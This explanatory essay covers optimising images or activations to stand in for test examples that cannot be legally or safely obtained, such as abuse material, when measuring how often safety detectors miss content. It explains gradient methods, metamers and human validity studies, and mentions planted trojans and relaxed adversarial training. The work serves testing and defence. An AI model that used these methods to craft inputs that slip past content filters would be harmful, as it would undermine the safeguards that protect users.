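# Optimised inputs as substitutes for scarce real test examples

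## Why real test examples can be missing and what a substitute must do

Many AI systems contain a component that recognises some kind of content so that the system can refuse, block or report it. Developers normally test such a component by counting how many real examples it catches. For some kinds of content they have few or no real examples, because the material is illegal to hold, dangerous, private or very new. They can instead make artificial examples by optimisation, adjusting random noise or an ordinary picture step by step until the numbers inside a model indicate the wanted category, and then test the component on the results. No published study seems to have tested this practice directly on material that testers cannot obtain, so the arguments about it draw on work on image classifiers, software testing, the interpretation of neural networks and the theory of measurement.

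Volcanic eruptions can stand in for the forbidden material. Imagine a country where owning a picture of an eruption is a crime, and a company there whose chat assistant accepts only text. The company has a detector that finds eruption content by reading the model's internal numbers. Writing about eruptions is legal, so the testers wrote thousands of passages, and the detector caught nearly all of them. Then the company lets users upload photographs and voice recordings. The detector still reads the same internal numbers, but the model now computes them from pixels and sound as well as words. Normally the testers would run a few thousand eruption photographs through the system to see whether the detector still works, but nobody at the company may legally own even one.

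A "detector" here is anything being tested on how well it recognises a category of content. It may be a separate classifier, the main model's own tendency to refuse, or a probe, which is a small formula that reads the main model's representation of an input, the list of numbers (activations) the model computes at a given layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and fires if the sum passes a threshold. The company is assuming that a photograph of an eruption and a sentence about one produce similar lists. This may be only partly true. Photographs might shift the numbers in the right direction but only half as far as sentences do. The sum would then fall short of the threshold, and the detector would miss pictures that the model has, in some sense, recognised.

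Suppose for a moment that the company could test properly, with 200 eruption pictures and 800 others. The results might look like this:

| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture shows an eruption | 188 (hits) | 12 (misses) | 200 |
| Picture shows something else | 40 (false alarms) | 760 (correct silences) | 800 |

Recall is the share of true examples that the detector catches, here 188 out of 200, or 94 per cent. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the remaining share, 12 out of 200, or 6 per cent. Both are calculated entirely from the top row, which the company cannot fill. It can collect millions of harmless pictures, but they can only be used to measure false alarms, not misses.

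A miss rate of 6 per cent is realistic even where data are plentiful. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, compared more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in captioned images, and the best found 94 per cent. In the billion-image datasets used to train image generators, the missed 6 per cent would amount to millions of pictures. The researchers could measure the miss rate because ordinary pictures of children are easy to obtain.

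### Why the examples are missing

Real test examples can be missing because the law bans them. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries, and Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that no standard evaluation dataset for it exists because researchers could not lawfully access the contents. The paper also cites the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which require strict safeguards for children's data of any kind. Testers may therefore have trouble collecting even the innocent photographs that a detector must learn not to flag.

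Real test examples can be dangerous to handle. For instance, a test set of working instructions for a biological weapon would be a hazard if it leaked. Reviewing such content can also harm people, and qualified reviewers are hard to find. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point to the psychological burden of reviewing model outputs about bioweapons, cyberattacks and hate speech, and to the scarcity of the expertise needed to judge them. For child sexual abuse material, Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks to reviewers.

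Even a fully authorised tester can have too few examples when real ones are rare. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting abuse imagery. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, 26,385 per cent more than the year before, which implies about 13 in 2024. A detector with a true miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all of *n* randomly drawn examples, so one that misses 20 per cent of videos would still have about a 5.5 per cent chance of catching all 13. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 examples and no misses.

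Real test examples can also be missing because a modality is new. A developer that adds video or audio to a text system has no archive of past uploads to draw on, and outside research may not cover the new modality yet either. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a companion summary by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues of their work, describes fundamental gaps in safety assessment for modalities other than text and calls the assessment of text-to-video models for abuse material broadly unexplored.

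### What the law lets testers do

The law restricts testers most tightly when the test examples are child sexual abuse material. In the United States, section 2252A of the federal criminal code, printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to knowingly possess this material or to access it with intent to view it, with a basic maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The section offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This defence protects someone who comes across an image by accident, but not a tester, who needs to keep hundreds of them. The section has no exception for testing or research.

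Developers also cannot lawfully generate the missing examples with AI. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain that US law prohibits even a failed attempt to generate child sexual abuse material, whatever the intent. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found no federal protection for companies or researchers who want to check whether a model can produce it. Arkansas has added an exception for adversarial testing to its possession law, but this does not protect testers from federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow safe harbour for such tests. To keep offenders from posing as safety staff, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's own employees and contractors.

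A few organisations do have access to the material. According to Kale and colleagues, reporting hotlines may hold it and train detectors on it, but may not generate it. Law enforcement may also generate it, but can lack the money or technical staff. AI developers are mostly limited to hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files that a hotline has already identified. In some cases they may also extract numerical summaries of material found on their own platforms and train detectors on them.

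Hash matching works well for images already in the database. A border scan in Britain can check a phone against the police database in about 15 seconds, but the UK government concedes that it will not find abuse images the database does not yet hold. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that from February 2027, if Parliament approves, large platforms in Britain will also have to detect publicly shared abuse material that nobody has seen or fingerprinted before. Only a detector that generalises can do this, and its miss rate on new material is the hardest figure for testers to measure.

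Britain has begun to loosen the restriction. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies are "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI can produce abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or face serious legal risk if they try. Parliament responded by including a testing defence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. That part of the Act has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only creates a power to make regulations. The defence protects a tester only once Parliament has approved the regulations and the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, has authorised that tester. An authorisation can carry conditions and fees, and the regulations may make it an offence to breach the conditions.

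The defence also may not cover every test of a detector. The UK government describes it as covering tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material or help to create it. Such a test could plausibly include a filter on an image generator's output. But a detector that screens users' uploads doesn't create anything, so the defence probably would not cover a team that only wants to know what such a detector misses.

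An optimised substitute can also be illegal, even though it is artificial. British law already covers computer-made images that appear to be photographs, so a tester who optimised a picture until it plainly showed the prohibited category would have made prohibited material. A picture that did not show the category would be safer to hold but a much poorer substitute. The most informative substitutes for this category are therefore off limits to anyone without authorisation, and work on the method itself has to use harmless categories.

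### What a tester wants to learn

Testers have other ways to work without the material. Some developers test harmless proxy categories. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn relies on authorised partners to report how its models perform. Suriyakumar and colleagues screen add-ons to image generators by their internal responses to random noise, without producing a picture. An optimised substitute has the advantage of entering the system as a user's upload would and passing through every stage up to the detector. How good the substitute must be depends on what the tester hopes to learn.

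The most modest aim is to confirm that the detector responds at all in the new modality. At the volcano company, the probe might read a layer that image information hardly reaches, or a software fault might let uploads bypass the detector. A single picture that makes the detector fire, even an odd-looking one, rules out a complete break. What else it shows depends on what the engineers optimised it against. If they adjusted the pixels until this detector fired, the result proves only that some pattern of pixels can set it off. If they optimised the picture against a different model's representation of an eruption and it then sets off the company's detector, that is better evidence that the detector responds to something about eruptions.

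Finding failures requires more of a substitute. The tester wants eruption pictures that the detector misses, and a miss counts only if the picture really shows an eruption. If a person sees only coloured smears, the detector may be right to report no eruption, however strongly another model registers a volcano. If a person can confidently say that the picture shows an eruption, even a single miss is a real fault, and engineers can look for its cause. The collection does not have to resemble what users upload, and a tester looking for faults has good reason to fill it with strange cases. However, a search that finds no faults is hard to interpret, because the detector may have faults in cases nobody tested.

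A safety team deciding whether to launch image uploads wants to estimate the miss rate, which is the share of real users' eruption pictures that will get past the detector. Confirming that the detector responds shows only that recall is above zero. A detector would pass that check whether it catches one eruption in a hundred or ninety-nine.

Running the check on ten thousand substitutes instead of one does not close the gap, as some invented numbers show. Say that half of the real eruption pictures are daylight shots of ash columns, of which the detector misses 2 per cent. Another 30 per cent show lava at night, with 5 per cent missed, and the remaining 20 per cent are blurred phone pictures taken through a car window, with 60 per cent missed. The true miss rate is the average of these, weighted by how common each kind is:

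0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 14.5%

Suppose the optimisation keeps producing ash columns in daylight, because those register most strongly, and the detector responds to them exactly as it does to real ones. The tester will measure a miss rate of about 2 per cent. A larger batch will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 14.5 per cent.

To get the right answer, the tester would need substitutes of every kind that the detector handles differently, each as hard to catch as its real counterpart. The tester would also have to weight each kind by how often it appears in real uploads. A company that may have no real eruption pictures has no direct way to measure those frequencies, such as how many eruption pictures are blurred.

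## How an input is optimised to trigger a category

Engineers train a neural network by showing it fixed examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input. To make an optimised substitute, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the network responds as they want. Researchers developed this method, called activation maximisation, to study what the individual parts of a network respond to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) credits Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing it.

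The volcano company would begin with a picture of random noise, or with an ordinary photograph. Its engineers run the picture through the model and compute a score for the category, such as the weighted sum that a probe produces. They then calculate the gradient, a list that gives, for each value in the picture, how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. They change every value a little in the direction that raises the score, and run the new picture through the model again. In symbols,

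xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇s(xₜ)

where xₜ is the picture after *t* steps, *s* is the score, ∇s is its gradient and η is the step size. The engineers stop when the score reaches a chosen level, or after a fixed number of steps.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, but one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for all of them. The same method works on other inputs made of continuous numbers. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) applies it to speech, and *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) applies it to recordings of brain activity, where the result hardly changed after 400 steps. Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

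Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's weights. If the scorer is a closed service, engineers can estimate the gradient from its scores alone. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, did this with a commercial moderation service while trying to make language models' answers safer. They made random changes to an input, recorded how much each change moved the score, and averaged the changes, weighted by their effects. Inputs with more values take more queries because the estimate is noisier.

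A classifier that chooses among several categories computes an amount of evidence for each, then converts these amounts into probabilities that add up to one. Engineers must also decide whether to raise a category's evidence or its probability. If "eruption" and "sunset" are the only categories and each has evidence of 1, each gets a probability of 50 per cent. Lowering the sunset evidence to −4 raises the eruption probability to 99.3 per cent, although the picture shows no more sign of an eruption than before. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports better-looking images from raising the evidence, but this can also raise the evidence for similar categories. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image optimised for "hartebeest", which is likely to produce strong evidence for "impala", another antelope. Similarly, an image optimised for "eruption" might partly resemble a bonfire.

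### A worked example

Suppose that an input consists of only two numbers, x₁ for red glow and x₂ for grey ash. Zero is the value in an average photograph, and 1 is one standard deviation above it, so few photographs go beyond 3 on either. Let the eruption score be

s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂

The gradient of this score is (2, 1) everywhere. With a step size of 0.5, each step adds 1 to the glow and 0.5 to the ash. Three steps take an average photograph from (0, 0) to (3, 1.5), with a score of 7.5. Nothing limits the search, so after 30 steps it reaches (30, 15), which scores 75 but doesn't resemble any real photograph.

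To prevent this, engineers subtract a penalty for unnatural inputs. A simple penalty is the squared distance from the average photograph, multiplied by a weight λ:

J(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂²)

With λ = 0.5, the gradient becomes (2 − x₁, 1 − x₂). It shrinks as the search proceeds, and each step covers half the remaining distance to (2, 1), where the gradient is zero. In general, the search ends at (1/λ, 1/(2λ)). Raising λ to 1 moves the end point to (1, 0.5), while lowering it to 0.1 moves the end point to (10, 5), well beyond any real photograph. The result therefore depends heavily on the weight λ, and a tester without real examples has little basis for choosing it.

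Engineers can also minimise the distance to a chosen target. For example, if the few eruption photographs they have seen average (1, 2), they can minimise half the squared distance to that point. With the same step size, each step again halves the remaining distance.

| | Score only | Score minus penalty (λ = 0.5) | Distance to the target (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
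| Step 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Step 2 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.75) | (0.75, 1.5) |
| Step 3 | (3, 1.5) | (1.75, 0.875) | (0.875, 1.75) |
| End point | none | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Score at end point | unlimited | 5 | 4 |

The penalty changes how far the search goes but not its direction, so the end point has twice as much glow as ash for any value of λ. The search will never produce a daylight eruption with no glow and a lot of ash, at (0, 3), even though that input also has a positive score.

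A penalty that accounts for correlations can change the direction too. Suppose glow and ash tend to occur together in photographs, with a correlation of 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of values is, given such correlations. If the engineers use its square as the penalty, again with λ = 0.5, the end point moves from (2, 1) to (2.5, 2). They need data to estimate the correlation, but they can use ordinary photographs.

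### Penalties for real images

Real networks need penalties even more than the two-number example does. Nguyen and colleagues maximised a network's score without a penalty and produced a picture that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks to a person like coloured static. With hundreds of thousands of values to adjust, a search can usually find many tiny changes that each raise the score slightly but together form nothing recognisable. Even a search that starts from a photograph of a school bus can end with a picture that still looks like the bus but that the network labels an ostrich.

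Engineers also use the squared-distance penalty from the worked example on images. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the resulting images as mostly grey and often unnatural, with a few edges and patches of colour. Other penalties are based on what photographs have in common. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so engineers can penalise the differences between them, called total variation. This removes much of the static but also discourages the sharp edges that real objects have.

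Engineers can also shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at random before each step. A pattern that raises the score only when every pixel is exactly in place will then fail on most steps, while a volcano should still raise the score when it is moved three pixels to the left. *Feature Visualization* found that even small random changes were very effective.

*Feature Visualization* ranks these methods by how strongly they constrain the input, from no constraint to picking the best match from a collection of real photographs. Stronger constraints make the result look more natural, but less of it comes from the network under study. A tester who uses a strong constraint is also making a strong assumption about what real examples look like. For example, a smoothness penalty tuned on holiday photographs might be wrong for blurred phone footage full of compression noise.

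### Where the target comes from

Because a substitute optimised against the detector's own score proves so little, testers usually want a target from somewhere else. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, give a formula that covers most of the options. They look for the image *x* that minimises

R(x) + C × ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

Here Φ(x) is the image's representation at some layer, Φ₀ is the target representation, R is the penalty for unnatural images, and C sets the balance between the distance and the penalty. This formula describes representation matching. Replacing the distance with a score for how far Φ(x) extends in the direction of Φ₀ turns it into activation maximisation. Matching has a natural end point because the distance cannot fall below zero, whereas the score can keep growing until the penalty stops it.

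Where a tester has a few natural examples, Φ₀ can be the average of their representations. With ten randomly drawn examples, each number in that average is typically off by about a third (1/√10) of its natural spread. That may be good enough, but rare examples are seldom a random sample. If all ten are photographs from one news agency's coverage of one volcano, the average will include whatever else those photographs share. The average also may not match any single picture, since five night shots and five daylight shots could average to a dusk that none of them shows.

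The choice of layer also affects how closely the optimised input resembles its source. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of the networks they studied keep photographically accurate information about the image, so matching one of those layers to a single photograph would largely reproduce it. Deeper layers discard more, and the researchers reconstructed four visibly different images from one list of 1,000 numbers taken from a network's last layer. A tester can therefore get several substitutes from one target, assuming the discarded details do not affect the detector. Mahendran and Vedaldi also restrict the match to selected components of the representation, so a tester who knows which components carry the category could leave the rest free.

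A tester with no natural examples in the new modality can take a direction from another one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define the common recipe, the difference of means. Engineers average the representations of inputs that have the property they care about, average those of inputs that lack it, and subtract:

v = mean(with the property) − mean(without it)

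The volcano company could compute *v* from its thousands of written passages and then optimise a picture until its representation lies far along *v*. This assumes that eruptions in pictures move the representation in the same direction as eruptions in prose, which is what the company wants to find out. The direction also reflects every other difference between the two sets of passages. If the eruption passages are news reports and the others are recipes, *v* will partly represent the difference between news reports and recipes.

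Some models, of which CLIP is the best known, are designed to place text and images in one space. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, which its developers trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. A written description can then serve as the target when optimising an image. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from noise and maximised the similarity between the image's embedding and that of a phrase such as "a peaceful sunset". They altered the image randomly at each step, penalised total variation and extreme values, and raised the resolution from 64 pixels to 128 and then 224. For many phrases, including some that combined unrelated ideas, the resulting image was recognisable.

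Using a text target assumes that a description and a picture of the same thing have similar embeddings, which may not be true. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that optimising images towards text produced mainly noise on ordinary CLIP models, but clearly recognisable features on versions trained to resist small hostile changes to their inputs. Image targets gave more realistic results than text targets. The paper suggests this is because of the "modality gap", the tendency of text and image embeddings to occupy separate regions of the shared space. Kazemi and colleagues did get recognisable images from ordinary CLIP models, probably because their random alterations and penalties removed much of the noise.

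One way to deal with the gap is to pull the search back towards real images. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) optimises an image embedding towards a text embedding and adds a Mahalanobis penalty based on the averages and correlations of a large collection of ordinary photographs. This penalty keeps the embedding in the region where photographs in general lie, but it cannot ensure that the embedding lies among eruption photographs, because a company with no such photographs cannot locate that region.

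Images optimised to match a text phrase also reflect the model's associations with that phrase. When Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for "a successful student in university", a classifier labelled 98 per cent of them as men. Some innocuous phrases, such as "a beautiful landscape", produced images that an automatic checker flagged as sexually explicit, so even testers using only harmless categories would have to screen the images.

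### Pixels, generators and activations

Besides choosing a target, the engineers need to choose what to adjust. If they adjust pixels or sound samples directly, the search can in principle reach any input a user could upload, but it can also reach an enormous number that no user would upload, and it tends to find those first.

Engineers can narrow the search by adjusting the input to an image generator. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced this approach. The generator is a network that turns a short code, in this case 4,096 numbers, into a picture. The engineers pass the code through the generator, pass the resulting picture through the model they are studying, compute the score, and send the gradient back through both networks to the code. Both networks keep their weights, and only the code changes:

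hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + η ∇s(G(hₜ))

where *h* is the code and G(h) is the picture. Moving one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the search adjusts whole shapes and textures. Nguyen and colleagues, who compare seven methods side by side, judge that this one produces the most natural colours and overall structure, though they call the judgement subjective.

The search can now produce only what the generator can draw. If the generator's training images included no eruptions, the search may combine sunsets and storm clouds, or fail to raise the score much. *Feature Visualization* points out that with a strong generator, it may be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the generator. A convincing volcano might show only that the generator can draw volcanoes and that the model steered the search slightly towards them. For prohibited material, a generator that can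 draw the category well would also bring back the legal problem of producing examples.

The engineers could also skip the input and change the activations directly. They might take the internal numbers that the model computes for a photograph of a quiet mountain, add some multiple of the eruption direction *v*, and run the remaining layers on the result. This is quick and requires no new picture, but it tests only the part of the system after the altered layer. The volcano company mainly doubts whether photographs produce the right numbers at that layer, and this method can't test that because the engineers set the numbers by hand. If the detector is a linear probe that reads the same layer along *v*, the test shows nothing new, because adding *v* raises the probe's sum by definition.

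### Latent adversarial training and pseudo-inputs

Changing activations directly has been more useful for training models than for testing them. In ordinary adversarial training, engineers look for small changes to an input that make a model go wrong, and then train the model to behave correctly despite them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, made the changes inside the network. Write *f* for the layers up to the chosen point, *g* for the layers after it, δ for the change and *y* for the correct answer. The two methods then look for the δ that most increases the model's error, in

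L(g(f(x + δ)), y) for ordinary adversarial training, and

L(g(f(x) + δ), y) for latent adversarial training,

with a limit on the size of δ in both cases. The training then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The changes did not aim at any particular category. They only had to make the model's answer worse.

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training, which alters a model's activations during training, could protect models against failures for which developers have no examples. They applied it to image classification, text classification and text generation. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and later checked whether training on clean data with altered activations removed them. They also tested the models against kinds of attack not used in training. In image classification, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary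 accuracy and resistance to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did. In text classification the advantage was only about 1 per cent. In some set-ups both kinds of training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also changes how a model represents refusal internally, so testers would probably have to recompute their probes and targets after using it.

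Casper and colleagues note that real inputs cannot produce every internal state. They regard this as an advantage, because training against a wider range of states may cover failures that nobody has managed to trigger with an input. They also clipped the altered activations to the range seen in the current batch of ordinary data, to reduce the risk of training on irrelevant states. Spending some training effort on impossible states does little harm, but if a detector misses such a state in a test, that does not show that it would miss a picture of an eruption.

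The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier proposed giving up concrete inputs for a similar reason. He wanted to train models never to behave unacceptably, even in rare situations, by having an adversary search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. But the adversary may be unable to construct some of those inputs. For example, a model might behave well until it is given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody had factored that number, so even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not produce the input.

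Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe a situation, called a pseudo-input, instead of producing the input itself. For the volcano company, a pseudo-input might be "an upload that contains an erupting volcano". Christiano set two conditions. It must still be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which a bad model fails. The first condition rules out descriptions that include the failure itself, such as "an eruption picture that the detector misses", because no detector could pass. Evan Hubinger developed Christiano's proposal in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

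Engineers cannot run a description through a network as they can a picture, so they must work out how the model would behave if the description were true. Hubinger concluded that this depends on transparency, the ability to see inside the model well enough to predict its behaviour. An altered activation is a cruder pseudo-input that engineers can run, and it stands for "some input that would produce this state". Hubinger also wanted to give more weight to pseudo-inputs that are likely to come up in use. By that standard, a state that no input can produce should get no weight.

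Such states may be very common. Mishra and colleagues proved that adding a direction such as *v* to a language model's activations almost surely produces a state that no prompt can reproduce exactly. There are finitely many prompts of any given length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted state will almost never coincide with one. Even if engineers chose the shift to match another prompt's state at one word, the states would almost surely differ at the next.

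The theorem concerns only exact matches. It does not exclude a prompt that comes close, and a detector might respond to such a prompt in the same way. Mishra and colleagues used two methods to search for prompts that reproduced the altered states in three language models, and found none that came close. Their result concerns text. Engineers can vary pixels much more finely than words, so an image may be able to get closer to a given state than any sentence can.

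A tester who finds an activation state that the detector misses can check whether a picture can produce it. The tester sets that state as the target Φ₀ and optimises a picture's pixels to bring its representation as close to Φ₀ as possible. If the distance falls almost to zero and the detector still does not flag the picture, the tester has a real input to examine. If the distance stays large, either no such picture exists or the search failed to find it.

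## Whether the optimised input still shows the category

A picture that brings a model's representation close to the target is a real input, but it may not be a picture of an eruption. The model learned its responses from photographs, in which a high eruption score usually accompanies a visible eruption. Training does little to determine how it responds to the other pictures an optimiser can produce.

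Ordinary software often rejects inputs it cannot handle. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function that raises an error when given a negative number. Image classifiers have no such check, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car will still return the name of an animal.

### Validity, realism and label preservation

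Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. They distinguish this from realism, because a heavily edited picture of a dog may look very unrealistic but still clearly show an animal. They also ask whether a valid input preserves its label, meaning that the label the person gives matches the one its maker intended.

Coloured static isn't valid. A crayon drawing of an erupting volcano is valid and has the right label, but it isn't realistic. If the volcano company's search is meant to produce an eruption but produces a convincing sunset, the picture is valid and realistic but has the wrong label.

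The label matters most in a test of the eruption detector, because the tester scores the detector's answers against it. A tester who assumes that every optimised picture shows an eruption will count some correct negatives as misses and some false alarms as hits.

### What people saw in generated test images

Software engineers use programs called test input generators to find images that a classifier gets wrong. A generator starts from an image with a known label and alters it until the classifier assigns it a different label. Engineers usually assume that the true label hasn't changed, so they count every such image as an error by the classifier.

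Riccio and Tonella checked whether images from five generators still showed the original category. They used three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet). The generators started from the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, from a pizza. Each made 100 images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet. Two of the 220 participants labelled each image or marked it as invalid, and the researchers set aside images on which the two disagreed.

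The table gives the share of images that people judged valid, followed by the share of those valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches of pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Faint noise across the image | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | The code given to an image generator | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
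| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of an image generator | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

Most of the images were valid, but on average only 38 per cent of the valid house-number images kept their label. A tester who trusted Sinvad would have reported all 100 of its house-number images as classifier errors. The two assessors agreed on 74 of these images and judged 67 of them valid, but only about six of the valid images still showed a 5. The others looked like different digits, which the classifier may well have read correctly.

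These generators push an image away from a category, whereas a tester making a substitute pushes it towards one. A search for errors tends to cross the real boundaries between categories, because turning a 5 into a 6 is an easy way to make a classifier output "6". A search for eruptions is less likely to cross them, so the 38 per cent figure does not predict how many substitutes will have the right label. Both kinds of search, however, score an image only by the model's response, not by what a person would see in it.

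The category also makes a large difference. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of image generator using the same search method and 364 human assessors. Diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, did best on complex photographs. When the search began with small steps, people judged 99 per cent of the misclassified pizza images valid, and 93 per cent of the valid ones still showed a pizza. For teddy bears, 92 per cent were valid, but only 49 per cent of those still showed a teddy bear. The type of generator, the classifier and the search were the same for both categories, so a tester cannot assume a good result on one category will carry over to another. On house numbers, no generator produced more than 15 valid images with the right label from 100 attempts.

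Wrong labels also tend to be more common among the apparent errors, because a classifier's output is more likely to differ from the intended label when that label is false. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model and a diffusion model to vary existing images. In a random sample of 300 of its images, people found only one that no longer showed the labelled category. Among the images that the classifier appeared to get wrong, people accepted only 82.7 per cent as valid.

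Substitutes that don't show the intended category can badly distort a miss rate. Suppose the volcano company makes 1,000 substitutes, of which 950 show an eruption and 50 do not. The detector misses 4 per cent of the eruptions, or 38 pictures, and correctly does not flag the other 50. A tester who trusts the intended labels will count 88 misses, fewer than half of them real, and report a miss rate of 8.8 per cent, more than twice the true rate.

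### Why automated checks pass incoherent images

Looking at every image takes time, so engineers have built automated validators. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both rely on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds images well only if they resemble its training data, so a validator can reject any image whose rebuilt version differs too much from the original. DAIV sets the limit by comparing the training images with a foreign dataset. SelfOracle sets it from the training images alone, in this test to reject only 0.01 per cent of ordinary images.

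Overall, the validators passed 84 per cent of the generated images and agreed with people 78 per cent of the time. They made opposite mistakes on different datasets. The handwritten digits in the training data all had black backgrounds, so even faint grey noise made an image look unlike them. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people could read.

On ImageNet, both validators passed every image, including all six that people had judged invalid. The autoencoders had learned to rebuild ImageNet's varied photographs from the edges, textures and patches of colour that make up almost any picture. Some of Sinvad's images were meaningless arrangements of these parts, but the autoencoders could still rebuild the parts accurately, so the error stayed low. DAIV's foreign dataset did not help, because its celebrity portraits share many small features with ImageNet photographs.

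The two validators gave the same answer as people on 87 per cent of the ImageNet images, but a program that always answered "valid" would have done just as well, because most of the images were valid.

The volcano company would probably have the same problem. It can train a validator on millions of ordinary photographs, but those are as varied as ImageNet. At best, the validator would indicate whether a picture is made of photographic parts. It would not check whether the picture shows an eruption, because neither method uses labels.

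A newer validator reaches 97 per cent accuracy, but it needs the original image. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that adds artificial fog, rain and snow to photographs of power-grid equipment. Their system compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures and sends uncertain cases to a person. This works because the equipment should still be visible through the snow. The comparison doesn't suit a substitute that began as random noise, which has no original, or one that began as a quiet mountain, which is supposed to stop looking like one.

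### Inputs that match a real example inside the model

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that matching the representation of a real picture is often no safer than maximising a score, even though the target comes from a true example. They started from noise and adjusted it until a network's activations at a chosen stage matched those for a natural image or sound. They call the results model metamers, after the term in human perception research for stimuli that differ physically but that people cannot tell apart.

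Volunteers then sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages of a network generally resembled the original picture. Recognition fell with each later stage, and for the last stages it was close to the 1 in 16 expected from guessing. Many of these late-stage images looked like noise, although the networks still gave them the same label as the originals. The activations usually matched almost perfectly, so the search had worked. Listeners also did much worse at identifying spoken words in late-stage metamers from two speech networks.

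Such inputs exist because the later layers discard information. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for how many directions of change go unnoticed. They apply it to networks that process graphs, but the same linear algebra holds for images. If an input has *d* values and the layer responds to *r* independent directions of small change, then the input can change in

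d − r

directions while the layer's numbers stay almost the same. For a picture with 150,528 values and a layer that outputs 1,000 numbers, *r* can be at most 1,000, which leaves at least 149,528 directions in which the picture can drift away from anything recognisable.

A close match also makes the metamer useless for testing a probe that reads the matched layer, because the probe will give almost the same answer for the metamer as for the original, whatever the metamer looks like. A tester who has the original's representation could run the probe on that instead. The same applies to probes that read later layers in the networks that Feather and colleagues studied, because once one layer matches, all the later ones do too.

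### Making the results more recognisable

Some changes to the network or the search make optimised inputs easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues improved recognition by changing how networks were built and trained, but late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images in every network they tested.

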